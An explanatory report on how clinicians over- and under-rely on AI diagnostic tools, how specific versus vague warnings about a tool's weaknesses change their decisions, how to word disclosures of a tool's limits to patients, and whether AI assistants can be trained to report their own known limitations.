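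A trial would not need to be very large. Suppose researchers offered every woman with a suspicious spot on her scalp an appointment with a dermatologist, and told a random half that the doctor's software misses more melanomas there. If the warning raised attendance from 60% to 70%, a trial with about 350 women in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because every woman would get the referral, nobody would go without care. The researchers could also ask each woman afterward what she thought the warning meant, and give the same warning about scalps to some patients with spots on their backs. If those patients began to distrust their results too, the warning would have made people more anxious without making them better at judging when the software is likely to be wrong.

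## Do clinicians use AI better when they know its weaknesses?

Clinicians probably use an AI tool better when they know exactly where it fails, though the most direct evidence comes from online workers who labeled birds and traffic lights. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes seems to help much less. In one trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a chatbot gave them bad advice.

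Clinicians' knowledge of an AI tool's weaknesses matters to patients because many safeguards rely on a clinician to catch the tool's errors. In workshops that Bjelogrlic and colleagues held at Geneva University Hospitals, 84% of participants rated human review of AI decisions as essential, but only 32% rated concrete examples and limits as essential. A reviewer who doesn't know a tool's limits has little reason to check one result more carefully than another.

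### Automation bias and the two rates

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with automated advice even when it is wrong. A radiologist may drop a correct diagnosis because the software gives a different one, or overlook a fracture because the software marked nothing. Carelessness can cause this, but so can a tool's reliability. When a tool is right nine times out of ten, most checks only confirm its answer, so a busy doctor learns that checking is rarely worth the time.

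Doctors can also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often doctors follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Either rate alone is misleading. For example, a doctor who ignores the software completely never follows wrong advice.

Suppose doctors use AI to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, and the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who rejects the AI's answer gives the opposite one, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer is always right.

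| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% (855 of 900) | 80% (80 of 100) | 855 + 20 = 875 |
| Vague warning | 85% (765 of 900) | 70% (70 of 100) | 765 + 30 = 795 |
| Specific warning | 94% (846 of 900) | 40% (40 of 100) | 846 + 60 = 906 |

Without a warning, the doctors do slightly worse than the AI alone. A vague warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", lowers both acceptance rates by 10 points, so the doctors reject 10 more wrong answers but also 90 more right ones. A specific warning, such as "this software often misses wrist fractures", makes them reject 40 more wrong answers and only 9 more right ones, and they then do better than the AI alone.

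The vague warning does damage for the same reason that hedging every chatbot answer can: most of the advice is right. If the AI is right a share $a$ of the time, and a warning lowers the first rate by $r$ points and the second by $w$ points, the doctors make more correct decisions only when

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 90% accuracy, the warning has to deter doctors from wrong advice more than nine times as strongly as from right advice.

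Few documented weaknesses identify errors as precisely as the specific warning in this example, which leads the doctors to reject 49 extra answers, 40 of them wrong. On the scalp, only about 0.9% of the skin device's "low risk" ratings are wrong, so it would make no sense for the family doctor to overrule them all, but he can send the patient to a dermatologist. If all 1,000 spots in the earlier example were on scalps, the device would clear 890 of them, including 8 melanomas, so a dermatologist who saw everyone it cleared would examine about 111 people for each melanoma found. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how long the waiting list is.

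### What happens when the advice is wrong

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians chest X-rays and diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice labeled as AI lower in quality. Wrong advice still made physicians less accurate, whichever label it had. A doctor's general suspicion of AI therefore offers little protection against its errors, just as patients' stated trust in AI poorly predicts what they do.

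How the software phrases its output can matter more than whether clinicians know its weaknesses. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to read summaries of mental health emergencies and choose between medical help and the police. A deliberately biased model recommended the police more often when the person in crisis was Black or Muslim. Participants tended to follow the model when it recommended an action, but when it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without it.

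Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations of a model's advice help clinicians. They showed clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with advice from deliberately biased models. One model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, the biased advice lowered the accuracy of the 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce this drop.

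Showing a heat map is different from disclosing a limitation. To benefit from the heat map, clinicians had to notice that the colored areas made no medical sense, infer that the model was using a shortcut, and discount its answer. A one-sentence warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 would have spared them most of that work, but the experiment did not include one.

Those models produced short verdicts or flags, but language models write fluent arguments, and doctors can question them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes the main trials. In an early one, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians who used it managed patients' care better but took longer. In a more recent trial, described in *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 US physicians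 got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI still did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

These averages don't show what happens when the model is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that tested this with 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

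The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, stresses that the physicians were free not to use the chatbot. Neither that freedom nor the course was enough to protect them. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### When citations make a wrong answer convincing

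Many medical chatbots cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with extracts from its sources. The physicians judged whether each extract supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

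Chanda and colleagues also calculated the two rates using only the decisions in which the advice could change the outcome. Physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they had started with a wrong answer and the model was right, and they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had started with the right answer and the model was wrong.

Both rates depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one source supported the model's answer:

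| | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source appeared to support the model's answer, physicians followed more of its advice, whether right or wrong, which is the opposite of the effect of a vague warning. Trusting a supported answer was usually reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. The risk came from extracts that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. A doctor who knew this could check whether the source proves the claim or only covers the same topic.

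The study weakly supports a warning about citations. The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been the ones physicians felt least sure about. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could flag weak search results or indicate whether a source proves an answer, but they have not tested either idea.

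### Telling people where a model fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) directly tested warnings about bad advice, whereas the experiments above tested the bad advice itself. In this study, 225 online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some also saw a message whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. A typical message, that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item, is very close to a case-level warning.

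Each person labeled 30 items. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of them. The other 10 came from two groups where it did poorly (40% and 20% accurate), such as two similar species of woodpecker.

The messages helped most with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people with no AI, because they trusted its mistakes. People who also saw the messages did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, and about as well as people with no AI, because the warning let them rely on their own judgment.

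With the fake reviews, the messages made no significant difference on the weak groups. The workers learned that the AI was probably wrong about very short reviews, but most people can't tell a fake review from a real one, so they couldn't improve on its answer. The satellite images were so easy that people got about 90% right without help. People who saw the messages had significantly higher overall accuracy than people without AI in two of the three tasks, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers in any task. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

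In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people an AI's weaknesses before they used it to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first recorded when 25 people relied on the AI and when they ignored it. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar images on which people had wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it, and a language model described each group in words. New participants studied these descriptions before starting.

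People working alone were 78.5% accurate, and the AI alone was 79.0% accurate. People who used the AI without any lessons were 77.2% accurate. With the lessons, their accuracy was 82.6%, which was significantly higher than without them and better than either people or the AI alone.

Everyone in that experiment, including those who had no lessons, first saw a card, similar to a model card, that described the AI and gave its accuracy for several kinds of image. People who saw only the card did no better with the AI than without it. The experiment had no group without the card, so the card's effect is unknown, but it was clearly less useful than the lessons. Hospitals shouldn't assume that emailing doctors a model card trains them to use the AI.

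The lessons made no difference in a second task, a multiple-choice quiz with help from GPT-3.5. People got 52.8% of the questions right alone, 75.0% with the AI and 74.4% with the AI and the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues think the gap in performance between the AI and the participants was too wide for the lessons to help. Someone who knows little about a subject can't do much with a warning that the AI is unreliable on it. Doctors could have the same problem when they ask a chatbot about a field outside their specialty, as users of OpenEvidence often do, and would then need someone to consult as well as a warning.

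The general pattern in these results probably applies to clinicians, but the sizes of the effects do not. A dermatologist has skills that an online worker lacks and may be better at correcting the AI once she knows to doubt it. She can also order a biopsy, whereas Cabrera's participants had to guess. But their AI was wrong on 60% to 80% of the items that carried a message, so those messages were much easier to use than a warning about scalps. The messages also appeared beside the item, while the family doctor had skimmed the test report a year earlier. The on-screen alerts that the FDA's draft guidance suggests would be closer to the experiment's conditions.

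No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to learn a tool's documented weaknesses and then measured both rates, so for now the case for specific warnings rests on these two laboratory studies and the arithmetic. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such messages short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what the user should do. This advice seems sensible for clinics, where doctors already dismiss many alerts.

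### Training, confidence scores and thinking first

The 20-hour course in the ChatGPT trial taught physicians about AI in general. They could not learn from it which of the six cases contained planted errors. The traffic-light lessons were much shorter and covered only one model's failures. These experiments differ too much for a fair comparison, but they suggest that a hospital should spend at least part of its training time on the tools its doctors use, including cases those tools got wrong.

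Confidence scores have the advantage of appearing with each result. If the scores are well calibrated, a doctor can accept the answers marked 99% and check those marked 60%. Poorly calibrated scores could make matters worse. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that little research has compared the effects of well-calibrated and poorly calibrated scores.

A score that is accurate on average can still hide a known weakness. A model that relies on a scanner's mark may report very high confidence whenever the mark appears. The skin device's scores could be accurate for its patients overall but too reassuring for those with spots on the scalp, so the doctor would still need to know about that weakness.

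Some software withholds its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease, possibly because they took a missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. Software that withholds an answer should therefore notify the clinician that it has done so and that the patient could still have the disease.

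Another approach is to make doctors think before they see the AI's answer. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research in which such designs reduced over-reliance but were less pleasant to use. People may also skip the extra step. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 6 of the 70 physicians did not follow the instructions for every case, and all 6 were in the group that was supposed to form an opinion first. Some of them pasted the case into the chatbot without their own answers.

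Asking for a second opinion can also lead people to reject correct advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment outside medicine, people who saw second opinions alongside an AI's recommendation followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected its correct advice more often. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When second opinions disagreed with the AI more often, people became more skeptical of everything it recommended, so the second opinions worked like a vague warning.

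Explanations can also persuade clinicians without informing them. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though some explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which heat maps made radiologists defer more quickly to both right and wrong diagnoses. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. An arrow pointing to a suspected fracture would do this, because a radiologist can look at the bone. Checking a paragraph of plausible reasoning, however, might take longer than answering the original question.

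### When doctors reject right advice

Some doctors already ignore too much good advice from AI, so warning them about its weaknesses could do harm. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined experiments with more than 300 medical professionals who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. The clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was usually about 80% accurate, and then gave a final answer.

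When the AI disagreed with them, the clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. This was often the right choice, since the AI was wrong in about a fifth of cases. But when clinicians started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer about twice as often as they corrected it. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one much less often, about a fifth as often as they kept the right one. In these experiments, under-reliance on the AI was a larger problem than over-reliance.

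The study's headline result, that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately only 28% of the time, understates how well they used it. When a clinician and the AI were both right, the researchers counted this as appropriate reliance only if the clinician then became more confident. A specialist who was already certain of the right answer therefore lowered the score. The comparison of mistakes is more informative.

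Doctors can also miss correct advice because they don't ask for it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* studied clinics in Kenya that had built an AI adviser into their records system. Eight months after its introduction, clinicians used it in 47% of visits. Some skipped it because they felt confident about the patient's complaint. They may have been right, but confidence is a poor guide to when to skip the adviser, because a second opinion is most valuable for errors the doctor doesn't suspect.

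These results are compatible with the evidence of over-reliance. A trial that plants errors measures how much harm wrong advice can do, so it will detect any over-reliance, but it reveals little about how often doctors reject correct advice. Cabitza's experiments measured both, with advice that was correct most of the time.

The kind of advice probably matters too. In Cabitza's experiments, specialists had committed to a diagnosis before the AI contradicted them. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial could consult the chatbot while they were still thinking, and it gave them reasons as well as an answer. Experience may also explain some of the difference, since Bjelogrlic and colleagues note that novices tend to over-rely on AI while experts may under-rely on it.

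The same doctors can rely on AI both too much and too little. Chanda and colleagues emphasize the physicians who abandoned right answers, in 17 of the 48 decisions where wrong advice could do harm. But physicians also rejected right advice in 61 of the 171 decisions where it would have corrected them. Under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance because the model was right much more often than it was wrong.

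The imbalance is even greater with a very accurate tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the same pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 477 readings (9.1%) pathologists were right with its help after being wrong without it. At that accuracy, a warning would be worth giving only if it reduced pathologists' reliance on wrong advice about 43 times as much as their reliance on right advice, which only a warning confined to a few recognizable cases could do.

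Hospitals would need to find out whether their own doctors tend to trust AI too much or too little. In Cabitza's experiments, the radiologists reading knee scans deferred to the AI in 13% of disagreements, while the orthopedic specialists reading spinal X-rays did so in 44%. A general reminder that AI can be wrong might make those radiologists dismiss even more good advice. Telling them exactly where the software fails could make them dismiss less of it, because they would also learn where they can trust the software. In Mozannar's study, people who were taught the weaknesses of the traffic-light detector chose its answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% among people who had no lessons.

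## What should a disclosure to a patient say, and when?

A doctor explaining where a tool fails is probably talking to someone who has never heard of a detection rate. The most useful thing to tell a patient is how often people with her result turn out to have the disease anyway, and what the doctor will do about that risk. The best time to say this is usually when she gets the result. There is good evidence on how to present such numbers, but most of it is about drugs.

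### From a detection rate to a patient's risk

Suppose a tool has a specificity of 90% for everyone. It detects 90% of cases in most patients but only 80% in one group. The 80% figure is of little use to a patient in that group whose result is negative, because it describes people who have the disease and she doesn't know whether she does.

Her doctor can work out what that result means by imagining 1,000 people like her. In a screening program where 5% of people have the disease, 50 of the 1,000 have it. The tool finds 40 of them and misses 10. It correctly clears 855 of the 950 healthy people. So 10 of its 865 clear results are wrong, or about 12 in every 1,000 clear results. The table shows the same calculation for other patients and for an emergency department where 30% of the people tested have the disease.

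| Per 1,000 people tested | Screening, most patients | Screening, the group | Emergency, most patients | Emergency, the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 50 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Have it, but the tool misses it | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Healthy, and the tool clears them | 855 | 855 | 630 | 630 |
| All clear results | 860 | 865 | 660 | 690 |
| Disease per 1,000 clear results | 6 | 12 | 45 | 87 |

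For sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$, the last row is 1,000 times

$$\frac{(1-Se)\,p}{(1-Se)\,p + Sp\,(1-p)}.$$

In both settings the tool misses twice as many cases in the group. This adds about 6 missed cases per 1,000 clear results in screening, but about 42 in the emergency department. Someone whose slow-growing cancer is missed in screening may have another test in a year or two, but someone with a missed blood clot in the lung may go home from the emergency department and die that week.

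The screening gap is minor only for an individual patient deciding what to do. If the program tests 100,000 people from the group, the tool misses 1,000 cases instead of 500, which is a very good reason for the maker to fix it.

The gap also matters much less to people the tool flags. In screening, 32% of flagged people in most groups have the disease, compared with 30% in this group. A doctor could reasonably warn only the patients who get a clear result.

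These figures are averages for everyone tested. A patient who arrives gasping for breath has a higher risk than the average person in the emergency department, so the doctor should treat the 87 as a starting point.

### What the drug trials found

Drug advertising shows how much the choice of number matters. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe an advertisement that said Lipitor reduced the risk of stroke by nearly half. The risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Many studies have found that patients and doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative figure. "This software misses twice as many cases in people like you" also gives only a relative figure. It is true in both of the settings above, so a patient can't tell from it which one she is in.

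Schwartz and Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page summary that lists the chance of each outcome with and without the drug. In a national randomized trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw ads with the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard ads. In another trial, described in *Dartmouth Medicine*, 72% of people with a box correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. Schwartz and Woloshin had an interest in the result because they founded and held shares in a company, Informulary. But the differences are large, and *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a 2018 randomized survey, also found that facts boxes helped readers.

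Risk communicators often recommend natural frequencies, which are counts from a whole group, such as "of 1,000 people tested, 50 have the disease and the tool misses 10 of them". The drug trials don't show that adding them to percentages helps. In one trial with 2,944 people, percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. But readers of a drug box only have to compare two rates. A patient who hears a detection rate also has to take into account how common the disease is, and counting people makes that much easier. If the doctor does the calculation for her, "12 in 1,000" and "1.2%" should both work as the final figure. Comparing "1 in 87" with "1 in 172" is a poor choice, because some people will take the bigger number for the bigger risk.

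The drug trials also support saying how good the evidence is and putting the most serious problem first. Among people who saw a short explanation that the safety of new drugs is less certain, 53% chose an older, equally effective drug over a new one, compared with 34% of those who didn't see it. An advertisement for the antidepressant add-on Abilify listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among common side effects such as headache and nausea, although 25% of patients on the drug had it in the trials, compared with 4% on placebo. A hospital could similarly obscure a tool's most dangerous weakness by listing it among everything else the software can get wrong.

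*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, recommends showing benefits and harms side by side. For an AI tool, this would mean reporting both how many cases the tool misses and how many doctors miss without it. A patient who hears only about the tool's misses may refuse it and end up with a less accurate reading. Hospitals often lack the figure for doctors working without the tool.

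### Labels for AI tools

The best-known label for a clinical model was written for clinicians, not patients. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed the one-page "Model Facts" label, described in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, after a team at their institution built a model that predicted deaths in the hospital. The team meant the model to prompt early conversations about palliative care, but someone then asked whether it could also decide who went to intensive care. The label therefore covers uses and warnings as well as accuracy. The example label, for a sepsis model, warns staff not to use the score after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation.

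Those warnings are good models for a patient's version because each tells the reader what to do. Most of the page would not help a patient. Sendak and colleagues consider AUC useless even to clinicians when an alert appears. They also wrote that the label needed rigorous testing before anyone adopted it. Duke's innovation institute now makes such sheets for its own machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

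A label for patients can't just be a shorter version of the one for clinicians. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study, participants suggested describing tools to clinicians in statistical terms they already know, such as P values and false positives, but few patients would find such a description helpful.

In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 patients a label designed for a phone screen. One version described a smartwatch that detects an irregular heart rhythm, and the other described software that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Several patients liked the screen about limitations because it seemed honest. But one wanted to know "what happens to the other 12 percent" if a tool is 88% accurate, and trusted the label less because it didn't say.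 Two others would have preferred a doctor to explain everything.

The label's first screen gave the smartwatch's accuracy, the clinician's endorsement and its FDA clearance, and put the limitations behind a button. Some participants seemed to stop thinking about the technology once they saw that a regulator had approved it. The accuracy figure was the share of alerts that were correct, so it didn't measure how often the watch missed the condition.

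In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, asking 340 US patients to compare labels for a similar invented smartwatch. Mentioning regulatory approval made people 19 percentage points more likely to trust a device, while mentioning high accuracy added 17 points and a doctor's oversight added 16. Mentioning tests on outside data, which could reveal a shortcut, added only 3 points.

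This is useful evidence about what persuades people, but a label that increases trust isn't necessarily a good one. In the heartburn trial, one drug was better, so the researchers could count how many people chose well. Zhu and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use the device. They also asked people whether the label was easy to understand, but didn't check whether they had understood it. They found that mentioning approval or a doctor's oversight made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. If a doctor's warning begins with "this software is FDA-cleared and I check every result", the reassurance may cancel out the warning.

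### The parts of a useful statement

A complete disclosure covers what fails, for whom, how often, how sure anyone is, what the hospital or maker is doing about it, and what the patient can choose. Suppose the invented tool looks for blood clots in the lungs on emergency scans, people over 75 are the group in which it finds only 80% of clots, and the maker tested it on 200 older people with clots.

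| Part | What the doctor knows | What the patient could hear or read |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Sensitivity is lower | The software can miss a clot |
| For whom | Patients over 75 | It misses more of them in people over 75 |
| How often | 87 per 1,000 clear results are wrong | About 9 in 100 people your age with this result have a clot |
| How sure | The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 74% to 85% | The true number is probably between 7 and 11 in 100 |
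| What is being done | A radiologist reads every scan | A radiologist will read yours within the hour |
| What she can choose | She could leave now or wait | I'd like you to stay until then |

The doctor doesn't have to say all of this aloud. Whether the risk is 7 in 100 or 11 in 100, the patient should wait for the radiologist, so the range can go on a printed sheet. A spoken version might be:

> The software didn't find a clot on your scan, but it misses more clots in people over 75. About 9 in 100 people your age with this result do have one. A radiologist will read your scan within the hour, and I'd like you to stay until then. If your breathing gets worse, tell a nurse right away.

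For the woman with the spot on her scalp, the figure to leave out is the device's miss rate. If she hears that it misses 4 in 10 melanomas on the scalp, she may think she has a 40% chance of cancer, when the real figure is 9 in 1,000. The family doctor could say:

> The device rated this spot low risk, and it's probably harmless. But the device is less reliable on the scalp. About 9 in 1,000 people with a low-risk result there turn out to have melanoma, so I'd like a dermatologist to look at it. If it grows, bleeds or changes color before your appointment, call us.

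If the maker had tested the device on only five scalp melanomas, the doctor should leave out the number and say that he isn't relying on the device there.

With a chatbot, no one else is there to arrange the next step, so the warning has to tell the user what to do. Someone who asks about a headache might see:

> Call 911 now if your headache started suddenly and is the worst you've ever had, or if you also feel confused, weak or numb. This chatbot sometimes rates emergencies as less urgent than they are, so don't let anything it has told you delay your call.

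The chatbot should show this warning only for symptoms where it could realistically miss an emergency, since a warning on every answer can cause more errors than it prevents. An error rate would be of little use to the user, who needs a list of danger signs. The maker can publish the rate on a linked page, with a date and version number.

A disclosure must offer only what the hospital can provide. In the Geneva workshops, Bjelogrlic and colleagues found that support for a guaranteed human contact weakened in the highest-stakes scenarios, because participants doubted that hospitals could provide one. Promising that a radiologist will read the scan within the hour is worse than making no promise if no radiologist is on duty.

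### Before use, with the result or on request

Telling patients before they use a tool makes sense when they can refuse it, choose an alternative or change how they use it. One patient interviewed by Yoo and colleagues had worn a heart monitor for ten days and pressed a button whenever his heartbeat felt wrong. A sentence at the start explaining that the device checked every beat by itself would have spared him ten days of worrying that he would miss a dangerous one. For the software used during surgery, participants wanted the information beforehand, and some wanted to sign a consent form.

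Most case-level warnings work better when given with the result. Before the test, the doctor doesn't know whether the tool will clear the patient or flag her, and a gap in what the tool detects matters mainly if it clears her. She may also forget a warning given three weeks before she needs it.

The rest can wait until the patient asks. A sensible arrangement is for the doctor to say two or three sentences, give the patient a page to take home, and offer the full test results to anyone who wants them. Preferences clearly vary, and *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a 2025 interview study, also found this for disclosure and consent. But any weakness that should change what a patient does belongs in the doctor's first few sentences. The patient shouldn't have to press a button to find it, as she would on the label by Yoo and colleagues.

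In an emergency, the staff need the warning first. If software may have missed a stroke, the doctor should order another scan and explain the software later. A patient who is awake can still follow an instruction, such as to report any new weakness. If she can't take part, her family may be able to, and the doctor can tell her about the software once she has recovered.

There is very little evidence on patients who struggle with reading or numbers. Only 4 of the people in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues had no education beyond high school. Even in that well-educated sample, high accuracy made people with strong health literacy 21 points more likely to accept a device, but those with weaker health literacy only 8 points more likely. The second group may have cared less about accuracy or found the figures harder to interpret, and the experiment doesn't show which. Giving such patients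 fewer numbers and a clearer instruction would be prudent. Doctors should also avoid calling a clear result "negative", which many people reasonably take to mean bad news. The simplest check is to ask the patient to explain in her own words what she will do next. If she answers "nothing, the computer said it's fine", the disclosure has failed, even if it was easy to read.

Translation adds another risk. Zhu and colleagues recruited only people who could read and write English, so their results may not apply to other languages. A hospital should have one person translate its standard warnings in advance and another translate them back, because a small error can turn "misses more clots" into "finds more clots". A chatbot should not translate its own warning if it is less accurate in that language, since the translation may contain the kind of error the warning describes.

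### Telling patients that a tool works less well for people like them

Some subgroup gaps are easy to disclose, such as a device's trouble with scalps, because few people will feel insulted. It is much harder to tell a Black patient that software is less accurate for Black men. If he takes this as another failure of medicine, he has a point, and the doctor shouldn't try to argue him out of it. She can make sure that the disclosure also gives him a reason to stay in care.

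The best reason is better care. The FDA's draft guidance warns makers that disclosing a significant risk to a subgroup may not control that risk adequately on its own. The same is true in the consulting room, where "this works less well for you" with nothing after it offers the patient a worse service and asks him to accept it. The doctor should arrange the extra step before she mentions the gap. For the man with the borderline prostate biopsy, she might say:

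> The software rated your tumor as aggressive, but I don't want to decide on surgery from that. About 3 in 10 of these ratings are wrong for Black men, compared with 1 in 10 overall. That's a fault in the software. I've asked a radiologist to read your scan without it, and we'll go through the result together on Thursday. Your biopsy gives us no reason to rush.

This wording places the fault in the product, whereas "The software has difficulty with Black patients" would make the patients sound like the problem. The surgeon shouldn't guess at the cause, but if she knows it, for example that the maker trained the software on too few Black men, she should say so, because patients will otherwise come up with their own explanation.

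The doctor should also describe the affected group as precisely as the evidence allows. If a skin device fails on dark skin, the warning should refer to skin tone, which the doctor and patient can both see, and not mention race. If the maker grouped its test patients by self-reported race, a man with one Black parent may not know whether the warning applies to him. If nobody knows, the doctor should tell him so, and he should get the second reading too.

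The patient should also hear how the tool can still help. In the screening example, a clear result lowers the risk of disease from 50 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000 even for the disadvantaged group. A patient who decides the test is worthless and stops attending would again face a risk of 50 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues found that information about what a device adds to usual care raised acceptance by 20 points among people of color and 12 points among white participants. They did not combine this information with bad news about accuracy, so their finding only weakly suggests that patients should hear about both together.

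If a disclosure said only that "accuracy may vary between patients", the man with the borderline biopsy could not tell that the warning was about him, because the same is true of every medical test. Some hospitals will be tempted to use this wording because it would offend nobody. A hospital that is afraid to be specific could instead offer a second reading to everyone with an "aggressive" rating, which would protect him without singling him out. This would cost more, and he would still be entitled to an honest answer if he asked why.

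Hospitals should test the wording with people from the affected group before using it, then check whether patients who hear it return for the second reading. If fewer return than before the warning was introduced, the hospital should change how it tells them, and perhaps who tells them. It shouldn't stop warning them, because the software would still be wrong for 3 in 10 of the men frightened by its results.

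## Can an AI assistant be trained to disclose its weaknesses honestly?

Developers can probably train an AI assistant to disclose weaknesses that someone has already documented, but they shouldn't expect it to identify its weaknesses on its own. Language models are poor at predicting their own failures, and ordinary training often rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt. For now, the safest approach is probably to give the assistant a list of its known limitations and train it to use the list.

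This question applies only to assistants that write text. The family doctor's skin device produces a rating, so its maker has to put any warning on the screen around it. A chatbot could write the warning itself, in words that fit the patient's question. Here, its disclosures count as honest if the weaknesses it states match those people have measured and it mentions them when they apply.

### Why a model can't report its own record

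A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote before its training ended. Researchers can measure the finished model's weaknesses only afterward, so that text can't include their results. If the woman asks a chatbot how well it judges spots on the scalp, it has to draw on other sources, such as articles about older models, and may fluently describe the weaknesses of a product that no longer exists.

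Even facts that are in the training text may not help much if they are rare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that models tend to fabricate facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A detection rate in one maker's test report is similar, because the model can't infer a figure such as 60% from anything else it has learned.

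A model might still be able to judge which kinds of task it does badly. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested this on 27 open and 6 proprietary models that accept images. Before a model answered any questions of a given kind, such as counting objects or reading charts, the researchers showed it two examples and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right. On average, the open models predicted that they would get 84% right, but they got 72%. Some of the strongest models underestimated their scores, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did so by 18 percentage points.

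The models were worse at ranking the tasks by difficulty. Given two kinds of task, an open model's predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The average score of the other models identified it 94% of the time. A good overall estimate can therefore be misleading. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall score of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score on finding small details in large images, which was one of its best tasks.

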